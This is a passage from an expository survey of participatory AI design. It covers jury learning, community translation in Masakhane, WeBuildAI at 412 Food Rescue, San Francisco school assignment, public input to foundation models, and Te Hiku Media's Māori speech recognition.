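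Jury learning uses predictions about individuals to let a developer choose whose views count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built it for rating how toxic online comments are, using 107,620 comments that five people each had scored from 0 to 4. It works like this:

1. A model learns to predict each annotator's score from the text of the comment, that person's past scores, and facts such as gender, race and politics.
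2. The developer specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black.
3. For each new comment, the system draws many juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's score.
4. It averages the scores within each jury and reports the result of the median jury, along with how much the juries varied.

The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its decision, so a developer can see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

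Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on comments not used in training. A standard classifier, which gives one answer for everybody, missed an individual's score by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating people as individuals. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The method also did better at predicting the average score of ten real annotators, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41.

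They then asked 18 content moderators, nearly all of whom worked on Discord, to design their own juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the original annotator pool's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed the system's decision on 14% of comments.

Those jurors are only predictions of how real annotators would respond, though. Nobody asks the annotators about the new comment, and they don't choose the jury or learn that they were simulated on one. Jury learning lets a well-meaning developer keep group B from being outvoted, but it gives group B no way to require this.

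The predictions are also least accurate for the people the method is supposed to protect, those who disagree most with other annotators. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that prediction error rose by about 2.5% of the squared range of the rating scale for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. To their surprise, the number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference, so asking dissenters to label more may not help. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

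Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want better predictions should work on guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense if people disagree because the task is unclear. But guidelines that lowered group B's rate from 60% to 20% would also make its members easy to predict, and there would then be little point in asking them.

Keeping the annotators' disagreement hardly changed accuracy on MuDAS. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two small Arabic language models in each of the three ways and scored them with macro-F1, which averages performance on sexist and non-sexist comments and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged 0.765 against the majority label when trained on majority labels and 0.774 with either alternative, a gap within the normal variation between training runs. Soft labels moved predictions closer to the annotators' split on contested comments but further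 from it on unanimous ones. Neither alternative could reliably identify the comments people would disagree about, which is what a moderation team would most like to know.

### How much contributors have improved models

Frey and colleagues used the two men's interpretations to build a new part-of-speech tagger for the Chicago tweets. They report that it was right 89.8% of the time, against 81.5% for an existing tagger that Carnegie Mellon University had made for Twitter in general, which cuts the errors by nearly half. This comparison doesn't isolate the two men's contribution, because the new tagger was also built for this particular set of tweets. To measure that contribution, the team would have needed a third tagger, built for the same tweets with help from people who didn't know Chicago.

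Participation in Masakhane, a community that builds machine translation for African languages, gave people a way into research, a benefit separate from higher model scores. Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, trace the community to a 2019 machine learning school called the Deep Learning Indaba, and list growing a community of African researchers as its first goal. Within about a year it had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries, according to Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*. It had no entry requirements or fixed roles, so somebody who joined to get school materials in her own language could follow a tutorial and end up training the model herself.

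The participants published 46 benchmarks, each a trained model with a score on a fixed set of test sentences. The benchmarks cover translation from English into 39 African languages, along with some translation into English and some pairs involving French. Participants trained and tested most of the models on text from JW300, a collection that missionaries had produced, so the scores gave little indication of how well the models would translate non-religious text.

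Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations of a Covid-19 survey and of TED talks in ten days, often with help from family and friends. The researchers then compared each translation with its corrected version using BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between two texts from 0 to 100.

| Language | Automatic score on JW300 | Covid-19 survey, against speakers' corrections | TED talks, against speakers' corrections |
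|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 48.9 | not tested | 60.5 |

For six of the nine languages tested, the scores based on human corrections were lower than the automatic ones, even though starting from the model's words should raise the scores. The Dendi score of 0.3 means that the speaker kept almost none of the model's translation. Yoruba and Igbo had about the same amount of training data and similar automatic scores, but the Yoruba model did far better on the survey. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed and the evaluator had to choose between. Differences between evaluators may also explain some of the gap, since two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only moderately.

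Most of these languages had no earlier system to compare with, so the study couldn't measure how much participation improved translation. It did show which models were useless outside religious text, which wasn't visible in the automatic scores. Participants were also starting to fill the gap in the data. A Nigerian team was translating its own stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a translator at South Africa's parliament helped the community get hard-to-reach public records.

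General-purpose models have since become much stronger, so it is unclear how much community labels still add. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared their small models, trained on roughly 1,500 labelled comments per dialect, with large models given only the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. On all three dialects together, the better small model scored 0.771 when trained on majority labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799, and the best of four large Arabic-specific models scored 0.693, slightly below a simple word-counting baseline. GPT-5.6 Terra's lead was small and depended partly on how the researchers combined repeated runs. Training on the three dialects together brought no clear gain over training on each one separately.

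A few thousand community labels may add little as training data for a company that can already use a model like GPT-5.6 Terra, but they were still useful as a test. Measured against the native speakers' judgements, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while the small models missed sexism that was implied rather than stated. A platform that switched from one model to the other would therefore start removing different people's comments, even though the models' overall scores were too close to show this difference.

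These results cover only labels on written text, so they don't show how much recordings, translations or people's rankings of a model's answers would add. The value of such data could be quite different for a language like Dendi, which may barely appear in a general model's training data. MuDAS also doesn't isolate the value of using native speakers, because no outsiders labelled the same comments for comparison.

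### What fixed tasks leave out

The Data Card Playbook is a tightly organised example of this kind of participation. It provides templates for writing data cards, which are structured summaries of datasets. Participants track the project's progress, identify stakeholders, describe who will read the card, and then evaluate and refine the draft. A participant could point out, for example, that readers won't understand how the data was collected, and the team could then fix the draft. Birhane and colleagues think such critical feedback can build trust, but they see little or no room for participants to discuss what the AI system is for.

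Contributors to other projects often know even less because, as Birhane and colleagues describe it, communication with them is mostly one-way. Some secrecy is good practice, since telling the MuDAS annotators which comments were checks, or what the language model had predicted, would have spoiled the data. But that doesn't justify hiding the purpose of the project or who will use it.

Even well-informed contributors may have no say over the categories. In Chicago, the two men's interpretations led to 26 themes, including mood, health, authenticity and the pursuit of status. The researchers reduced these to aggression, loss and "other", because they wanted to detect what might lead to violence. The choice was defensible for that purpose, but it put most of what the men had explained about their neighbours' lives into "other".

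Better data can also make a harmful system work better. *Power to the People?* gives the example of computer vision that targets refugees, which harms them however accurate it becomes. The Chicago data could easily have improved a harmful system too. *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter* (2016) describes software that automatically identifies gang members' profiles, and presents better surveillance as one of its uses. Frey and colleagues decided to share their data and methods with violence-prevention groups but not with the police, and they require outsiders to apply and sign an agreement.

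Police could use local knowledge to clear people or to put them under suspicion. One of the experts in Patton and colleagues' study recognised an apparent reference to a killing as a lyric by the rapper Lil Durk, which would clear the person who posted it. But the experts also marked far more tweets as aggressive than the students did, so a model trained on their labels could bring more teenagers under suspicion. The safeguard was the researchers' decision about access, because labelling the tweets gave the experts no control over who would use the labels.

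Open data raises a related problem. Masakhane published its models and datasets for anyone to use. This helps a student in Cotonou who has no budget, but it helps a large company more, because the company has the computing power to turn the data into a product. Birhane and colleagues worry that firms could take most of the profit and become the accepted authorities on African languages. Māori speakers kept control of their recordings for much the same reason. Licences and pay can return some of the value to contributors.

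Still, there are good reasons to use small, well-defined tasks. They are quick. Patton and colleagues' experts got through their tweets within about 48 hours of receiving them, and Masakhane's evaluation took ten days. Their results are measurable, so a team can find out that a method failed, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did. They can also help people whom technology has served badly. In 2020 Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no Wikipedia articles, so a translation model for it was worth having even if the participants never discussed the future of AI. Many people would also rather do two hours of paid work than join a committee.

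This kind of participation takes more work than its low cost suggests. Masakhane's evaluators were volunteers, so the project did not pay for the time they gave. Labels also go out of date. Alliances and slang in Chicago changed so often that Frey and colleagues had to keep going back to their experts. Sloane and colleagues argue that a system needs new contributions, and a budget for them, each time it moves to a new setting.

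The case for bounded tasks is strongest when contributors will use the system themselves, as a Luo speaker might use a translator, because they benefit directly from a more accurate model. The case is much weaker when others will use the system to judge them. For example, a teenager in Chicago gains from a more accurate aggression detector only if the people who act on its warnings want to help him.

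## How participation is used to improve the design process

Participation for process improvement lets outsiders help decide how a system should work, which people who label photos or tweets can seldom do. Organisers must choose when to involve people, whom to invite, which decisions to open to them, how to gather their views, how to turn those views into a specification engineers can build from, and how to report back.

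*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a project that dealt with all six. The researchers spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the non-profit when they have surplus food. Dispatchers on its staff choose an organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, to receive the food, and volunteers drive it there. The researchers wanted donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to design the software that would recommend a recipient for each donation.

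### When to start, whom to invite and what to open

Participation began after 412 Food Rescue had decided it wanted matching software, but before anyone had written it. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

The staff had not settled how to balance equity (more food for organisations in greater need) against efficiency (short drives). Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may need the food less. The project opened this decision to participants. Lee and colleagues think an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm alone when it has a legitimate measure to aim at, as it would if the only goal were to cut volunteers' driving time. Opening a decision to participants makes sense when people could agree on all the facts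 and still want different things.

Such a decision can fail when specialists make it for everyone, as happened in Boston. The city had software for setting school start times that was meant to reduce racial disparities. According to Lee and colleagues, its developers and the policymakers overlooked other things that families cared about, the community objected, and the city never adopted the software.

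412 Food Rescue emailed its contact list to find participants, and the researchers answered replies in the order they came while checking for a mix of experience. They recruited eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and a handful of volunteers, and added the three employees who oversaw matching. All but one were white. Those who answered an optional questionnaire had an average household income of $65,700. The researchers paid everyone $10 an hour.

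The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that 412 Food Rescue did not have clients' contact details, for privacy reasons, and that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them and so could not weigh the effects on drivers or donors. The first reason is a real obstacle, but the second is less convincing, because a client who knows nothing about volunteers' mileage may still know that her pantry runs out of food by noon. The researchers planned to include clients in the next version, with some teaching beforehand.

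Few projects let outsiders choose a model's inputs or how engineers test it, perhaps because these choices look too technical. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, tried this with visitors to a music-themed citizen science website. The visitors first played a game in which they guessed whether AI had generated a piece of music, then answered questions about a hypothetical system for predicting which low-income Americans have public health insurance. An agency might use such predictions to target information campaigns, and people the model wrongly marked as insured would miss out.

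Four of the questions concerned the model:

- which racial groups' data to include
- whether to use race and sex as inputs
- whether to sort incomes into bands
- whether to use a simple model or a more complex one

Another four questions were about testing, such as whether to compare every racial group or just compare the majority with everyone else. The first four questions alone allow 16,352 models, and with the testing options there are 784,896 combinations. The researchers explained the trade-offs of each question in plain language, and people could skip a question, say they didn't understand it, or propose something else.

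The 517 participants coped fairly well. At most 10% said they had not understood a given question, although many skipped questions. About half chose to keep all the racial groups, out of 511 possible combinations. Participants split almost evenly over which error matters more for fairness. The options were to compare groups by sensitivity (the share of insured people the model correctly identifies) or by precision (the share of people marked as insured who really are).

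Simson and colleagues then trained all 16,352 models. The most popular one came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal performance across racial groups. This is encouraging, but the winning answers were to keep every group, use every input, leave incomes as they were and choose the complex model. Someone who preferred to leave the data alone would have given nearly the same answers without understanding the trade-offs.

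The second most popular answer about racial groups was to use only data from white people. Simson and colleagues suspect that their introductory text may have encouraged this answer, and they warn against relying on majority votes. They suggest that participants could rule options out, leaving engineers to choose among the rest. That seems a better use of a brief online survey, since recognising an unacceptable option is easier than finding the best one. Their respondents were a convenience sample with no stake in the result, so a real agency would have to ask the people its predictions affect.

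### How to gather views

Interviews are useful before there is a list of options. Lee and colleagues took the factors for their software from earlier interviews with people involved in the service, keeping those that came up most often and had reliable data. They chose eight, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area a recipient serves and the number of weeks since it last received a donation. They left out how quickly an organisation could hand out food, which interviewees had also mentioned.

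The next step was preference elicitation, which means collecting people's rankings or choices so that they can be combined into a rule or model. In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and said which should get a donation. From these answers the researchers estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. The resulting model scores a recipient by adding up its factors:

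score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

Suppose a volunteer's answers imply a weight of 0.6 on poverty and −0.4 on travel time, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area (poverty 0.8, travel 0.5) scores 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28. A nearby pantry in a richer area (poverty 0.3, travel 0.1) scores 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14, so the model ranks the distant one higher. The method assumes some random variation around these scores, because people do not always answer consistently.

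In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. They later answered 50 new pairs and saw how well these rules and the model learned from their choices predicted their answers. For the 14 people whose figures Lee and colleagues report, the learned model agreed with 83% of a person's answers on average and the hand-written rules with 78%. Agreement for the learned models ranged from 56%, little better than chance, to 94%. Of the 15 people who then chose the model that represented them best, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

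The same person sometimes expressed different views under the two methods. When one employee of 412 Food Rescue compared pairs, she thought of daily operations and favoured short drives. When she wrote rules, she prioritised income and poverty. She eventually chose the learned model because it was closer to what mattered in practice, though her rules had appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking. A participant from a shelter and food pantry chose his rules because he thought policy should come from principles, even though they predicted only 76% of his answers and his learned model predicted 90%. A planner who uses only one method may therefore be unknowingly choosing which of a person's views to hear.

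Workshops are better suited to standards that people apply but can't state. An experienced editor, for example, may see at once that a passage falls short but struggle to name the principle behind that judgement. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia on a new interface that uses a large language model. In the first workshop, the editors discussed how AI might affect the way people get their knowledge. In the second, they judged passages that a language model had generated, first alone and then together, and worked out what their judgements had in common.

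The outcome was a written editorial standard that lists the conditions generated text should meet. The editors can revise it as the system changes. They can also read it and dispute individual lines, which is harder to do with a set of weights estimated from someone's choices.

### How to combine views into a specification

To get one recommendation out of many models, Lee and colleagues used the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each position in a ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose five people vote like this:

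| Voters | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | A | B | C |
| Two people | B | C | A |

A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2, so B wins. If C is taken off the list, first place is worth one point and A beats B by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

All five voters prefer B to C, so C could not win. But it affected the result because B's two supporters could rank it between B and A, which doubled the gap in points between those two options on their ballots. An organiser who wanted B could therefore decide the outcome by adding an option that everyone likes less than B, even if every vote is honest and the count is correct.

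At 412 Food Rescue, the menu for each donation was a long list of eligible recipients, which would be hard to rig in this way. The list of eight factors was probably the more important menu, because no ranking could reflect differences between recipients outside those factors.

Participants also decided how much each vote should count. All but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and the researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed. Each group then split its votes evenly among its members' models. There were 23 models across all groups.

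| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One employee's model thus counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. Participants' main reason was that the staff know the whole operation, and nearly everyone, including donors, gave donors the least weight. But participants may also have deferred to 412 Food Rescue because the project was its own. Eight of the 23 people whose models were used dropped out before the session for checking them, so they never confirmed that their models were right.

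Lee and colleagues distinguish this direct form of participation from a mediated form, in which designers listen to people's views and then write the rules themselves, as in the housing department's evening meetings. The direct form leaves designers less room to misread what people said. Even so, the software only recommended the top twelve recipients and let the dispatcher choose among them. Almost all the participants wanted this, since she might know things that the data did not include.

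### Reporting back, and what the software achieved

Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that found that telling people what came of their input is among the steps organisers are least likely to take, and they built this step into their software. Beside each recommended recipient, the screen showed its score out of the maximum, how each group had ranked it on average, and the factors on which it stood out. Participants also saw their own models next to the average for each group.

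This affected both the organisation and the participants. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. She saw that many did not, and wondered whether she had been listening mainly to those who complained. Eight participants came to view 412 Food Rescue more favourably, some because they now knew how hard the choices were. One volunteer's trust fell because she could see that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. Her reaction is a good sign for the method, since feedback that could only please people would not be very informative.

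But greater trust is weak evidence that participants had influence. One donor judged the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, and he could have felt the same even if they had ignored his input.

Lee and colleagues ran a better test by checking what the algorithm would have done with 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed over five months in 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
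|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index (0 is an equal spread, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Food would have gone to more organisations and to poorer areas without longer drives. The achievement was to do all three at once, because spreading food evenly is easy on its own, as choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32.

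The comparison was a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers work under. It also does not show that participation caused the improvement. A competent analyst might have done just as well by choosing sensible weights for the same eight factors, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The participants did provide a reason to accept one set of weights over another. The researchers published before the software was in use, so they could not say whether dispatchers would follow it.

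### What preferences leave out

In 2011, San Francisco's school district began using a much larger system based on people's preferences. Families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as capacity allowed. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018, segregation had worsened, families were unhappy, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

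In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and concluded that satisfying individual preferences can work against justice. They dispute three assumptions behind preference-based systems.

The first assumption is that people already have fixed preferences that only need to be collected. Parents had 72 elementary schools to choose from, and learning about them took school tours and hours online. They relied on each other's advice, and well-off white parents told interviewers that their peers strongly preferred a small set of schools, often ones with many families like their own. The rankings therefore reflected parents' prejudices and differences in their free time.

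The second is that a ranking covers everything that matters. A family without a car could not realistically choose a distant school that had no bus. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in the neighbourhoods where underserved pupils already lived, which families could not express by ranking existing schools. The form also gave them no way to say that it asked the wrong question.

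The third assumption is that adding up preferences gives the best result for the group. Robertson and Salehi point out that San Francisco's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still enrolled in underserved schools. An algorithm that measures success by satisfied preferences would have counted this as a success.

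How far the objection applies elsewhere depends on what people are asked to rank. Parents ranked schools for their own children, whereas most people at 412 Food Rescue were judging which others should get food, which is closer to voting on a policy. Robertson and Salehi accept that eliciting preferences can build trust when participants have roughly equal power and resources, and cite *WeBuildAI* for this. Their second point still applies there, because a participant comparing two recipients could not say that the service needed more volunteers in poor areas, or that some organisations needed a fridge.

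Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which is that the same person may not give the same answer twice. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants did up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers included the same six pairs in every session but changed the order in which the patients and their details appeared.

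When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals were also consistent, giving their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the second of two studies. They were less consistent on controversial pairs. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had spent less time on the waiting list. Overall, 53% of the answers favoured the first patient, and individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time. Across both studies, the average rate of departure for controversial pairs was between 10% and 18%. People were less consistent when they found a choice difficult.

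Preferences are therefore least reliable on contested questions, which are the ones most worth asking the public about. If thousands of people answer, random wavering may largely cancel out, though Boerstler and colleagues did not study whether group results change. Wavering matters more in a small project. At 412 Food Rescue, three employees' models held 46% of the votes, so a change in one employee's answers could have shifted the recommendations. Asking the same questions on two different days would be a simple precaution.

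Changing one's mind can also be a sign of learning. A volunteer at 412 Food Rescue initially favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others. While writing her rules, she decided that size should not matter, then checked that view against new pairs. Advocates of deliberation answer both criticisms in roughly this way. If people form preferences while they think and talk, organisers should give them information, time and other people's reasons before recording anything.

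Robertson and Salehi want families to discuss which features of a school the system should consider, and to state how much each matters to them instead of ranking schools by name. Families could also help set the system's rules, such as whether siblings or neighbours get priority. Such discussions need good evidence. In 2014, San Francisco officials rejected a proposal to give local children higher priority than those from underserved areas, after a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, showed them a simulation in which it would set back fair access. Robertson and Salehi want families to have tools like this simulation too, along with help with transport and childcare.

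Deliberation takes longer, so fewer people can join, and confident speakers may dominate. It could also produce views that are better informed but no more stable. Researchers could test this with Boerstler and colleagues' method by repeating the same questions before and after a discussion. Deliberation does at least let participants point out a missing option, though this helps only if the organisers are willing to add it.

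### Public input into general-purpose models

These methods were designed for systems with a known purpose. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, may write school essays and summarise medical records, so it is hard to say who its stakeholders are or what to ask them.

Companies were already finding participation difficult before such models became widespread. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed twelve people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them practitioners in commercial AI labs. Most were already interested in participation, but few could describe participatory work they had done themselves. The most common form was consulting outside experts, usually about a product's design or usability.

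The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It was expensive, no one was clearly responsible for it, and the staff who took it on got little credit. Companies had no incentive to publish what they learned, and some saw their methods as a trade secret. Many interviewees worried about exploiting people, and one recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Participation was easier in teams with a specific product, because people could picture how the product would affect them. When one company gathered members of the public to discuss AI models in general, the exercise lacked focus and the company saw little use in the results.

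These accounts come from twelve of the 47 people the researchers invited, and they are about four years old. Since then, some of the largest labs have tried to gather public input on how their models should behave.

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, is the best-known attempt. A constitution is a written list of principles that developers use in training, such as an instruction to choose the most respectful response. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. A sample of 1,000 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on candidate principles and could submit their own. Anthropic kept the principles that won broad agreement and used them to steer a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others.

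Participants could add their own principles, which is an advance on ranking a fixed list. But Anthropic left out principles on which the public was divided, including whether a model should put individual or collective good first. Leaving them out is defensible, because a narrow majority is a poor basis for a rule that will apply to everybody, but it meant that public input settled the questions on which people already agreed and the company decided the divisive ones. The Borda count at 412 Food Rescue, by contrast, produced an answer however much people disagreed.

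In 2023, OpenAI's grant programme Democratic Inputs to AI paid outside teams to develop ways of collecting public views, including online votes, chat room discussions and focus groups. Suresh and colleagues found that many of these projects gave no explicit guidance on how to use the results. In 2025, in an exercise it called collective alignment, OpenAI itself surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two largely agreed, and OpenAI revised the document to address some of the differences. Public input therefore led to changes in a text that anyone can read, although the company decided which disagreements to act on.

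Suresh and colleagues assessed the methods in use by early 2024 against Delgado and colleagues' four degrees of influence, which range from consultation to ownership. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare pairs of outputs, and their influence never goes beyond consultation. Projects like Anthropic's rate higher on their goals and on whom they include, but they still rate only as consultation on what is at stake, because participants have no say over the training data, the model's uses or its release.

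They call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two reasons for it. The first is that a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. The second is that a model meant for every setting has no particular setting that people could know well, which would be true even if a university or a government were in charge. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but her experience helps much less with weighing principles such as being respectful or conveying clear intentions, as people did in Anthropic's exercise.

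### Participation between the base model and its uses

If people know their own settings best, it makes sense to involve them closer to those settings. Suresh and colleagues propose three layers. The foundation is the general-purpose model, and the surface is a specific tool in a specific place, such as a chatbot at one clinic. The subfloor sits between them and is where a whole field, such as health care or journalism, shares data, tests, rules and ways to complain. They want non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups to run the subfloor, rather than the company behind the model.

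One of their hypothetical cases is software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. It has to understand many accents and dialects, and a mistake could end up in a patient's record. The model's developer is too far away to know which errors matter most, and a single clinic has too little data to test for them. Patient groups could fill the gap at the subfloor:

1. Each group collects speech from its own community and names the risks that worry it most. A group in a mainly Black community might name maternal health.
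2. The groups pool their recordings, adapt a shared model and test it for all the risks they have named.
3. Each clinic and its patients look at the results and decide whether they want the tool.
4. If they do, they add checks of their own, for instance on the questions that their patients ask most often.

The middle layer saves every clinic from repeating the same work, and the third step lets people reject the tool. In another case, participants put pressure on an AI company. A single writer can do little if the company trains on her articles, but a union such as the NewsGuild could negotiate licences and payment for all its members at once.

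The Nordic encyclopedia is a real example of participation that adjusts an existing model. Enni and colleagues start from the fact that the encyclopedia's language model arrives already adjusted to its developer's values. The editors' standard is a way of adjusting it again for one institution. The editors knew their readers and what a good article looks like, so they could give specific guidance, but their standard still builds on a model whose training they did not influence.

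That is also the main weakness of the layered proposal. An adapted model inherits the limitations of the one beneath it, and a subfloor has power over the developer only if enough of an industry acts together. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that when a tool causes harm, the people responsible for each layer can blame those responsible for another. They also acknowledge that a subfloor covering a very large field could become as remote as the company it was meant to balance, and that the extra work often falls to people with little time. Their three cases are illustrations, so it is still unclear whether patient groups could pay for the testing or agree on its priorities. The proposal is still more promising than asking a national sample to approve general principles, because it gives people questions they have the experience to answer.

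### Why designers keep the agenda, and when that is acceptable

Nearly all of these projects started after someone had decided to build something. The eight questions on the citizen science website did not include whether anyone should predict people's insurance. Participants at 412 Food Rescue could decide how much poverty should count, but not whether to spend the money on another dispatcher instead. Members of the public voted on Anthropic's principles, but not on whether to train the model. This limit defines process improvement and does not mean that a project has failed.

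There are often good reasons to give participants a say in how a tool is designed but not in whether it is used. An organisation that has to run a service and answer for its mistakes has a fair claim to choose its own tools, and 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers had more work than they could handle. Product teams interviewed by Groves and colleagues also found that bounded questions get answers someone can act on. And a say over only the rules can still send more food to poorer neighbourhoods than no say at all.

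These reasons are strongest when people can decline to use the system, or when a body accountable to them has already decided whether it should exist. A food pantry can turn down a delivery, but a San Francisco family that cannot afford a private school has no way to opt out of the school assignment system. Ending that system took a vote of the school board, and nothing a family wrote on its list of schools could have done so.

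## How a community sets the agenda itself

Participation for collective exploration starts before anyone has decided to build a system. The people taking part begin with a need, and software is only one possible answer to it. Birhane and colleagues describe the process as a continuing discussion whose direction nobody can fully predict, but a project has to get through roughly five steps:

1. A community organises itself, or an outsider approaches one that already exists and its members choose who will take part.
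2. Members say what they need, in their own terms.
3. They decide whether any technical system would help.
4. If they want one, they choose the data, the method and the terms on which other people may use the result.
5. They keep the right to stop, even after the system works.

Any working model is a by-product, and in the most exploratory projects the only result may be what people learn from each other.

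Sometimes the third step shows that machine learning is unnecessary. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes Te Whata, a data platform developed by a trust that Māori tribal leaders set up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribes used it to look up Māori vaccination rates by neighbourhood and decide where to send their outreach workers. They needed access to figures that the government already had, and a predictive model would have added little.

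### How Te Hiku Media came to build speech tools

Te Hiku Media, a charity in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, began as a Māori radio station. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), it belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the region. Its main concern is te reo Māori, the Māori language, which the government suppressed for decades. In 2024 about 71,000 people spoke it fluently or nearly so.

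The agenda came from a meeting with elders in 2013. Lee recounts in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post for the chip company NVIDIA, that the elders wanted the station's old recordings, then on cassettes in boxes, to be available online. The big video and audio platforms would have required Te Hiku to sign over some of its rights, so Te Hiku built its own platform, which now holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century.

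Speech recognition only came up later, as a way of making the archive usable. Typing out the recordings by hand took too long, so in 2016 Te Hiku began working on software to do it. The software had to learn from speech paired with matching text. Elders came to the station to read phrases aloud, but Te Hiku needed far more speech than they could provide, including speech from children and people who had learned the language as adults.

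In 2018 Te Hiku therefore held a contest. According to *MIT Technology Review*'s account, reposted as *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022), the team contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the one that submitted the most recordings. One educator, Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases by herself. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech.

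The prize came to $2 for each person who signed up, and only one group could win it, so nearly everyone took part without being paid. Komen attributes this to people's trust in Te Hiku, which had promised to act as guardian of the recordings while contributors kept ownership.

Most of the 2,500 contributors did not set the project's agenda. Te Hiku had already chosen the goal and the method by the time they read their phrases, so they had no more say than a paid labeller would have had. The project still counts as collective exploration because the need came from the community's elders and an organisation belonging to the five tribes could have dropped the software at any point.

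### Judging the software by the community's own standard

Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), who work at Te Hiku, report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the error rate of Te Hiku's software for te reo Māori fell from 27% to 10%. Lee gives the accuracy as 92% for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixes it with English. The software now runs an online transcription service called Kaituhi, and Te Hiku also makes a pronunciation app called Rongo.

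The 10% comes from a test that Te Hiku made itself, because its language experts thought poorly of the standard one, FLEURS. FLEURS consists of Wikipedia sentences translated into many languages. The Māori part has four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly. The translator rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" with a word that describes a heavy object or a heavy heart. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers talking about subjects such as their upbringing, politics and going to war.

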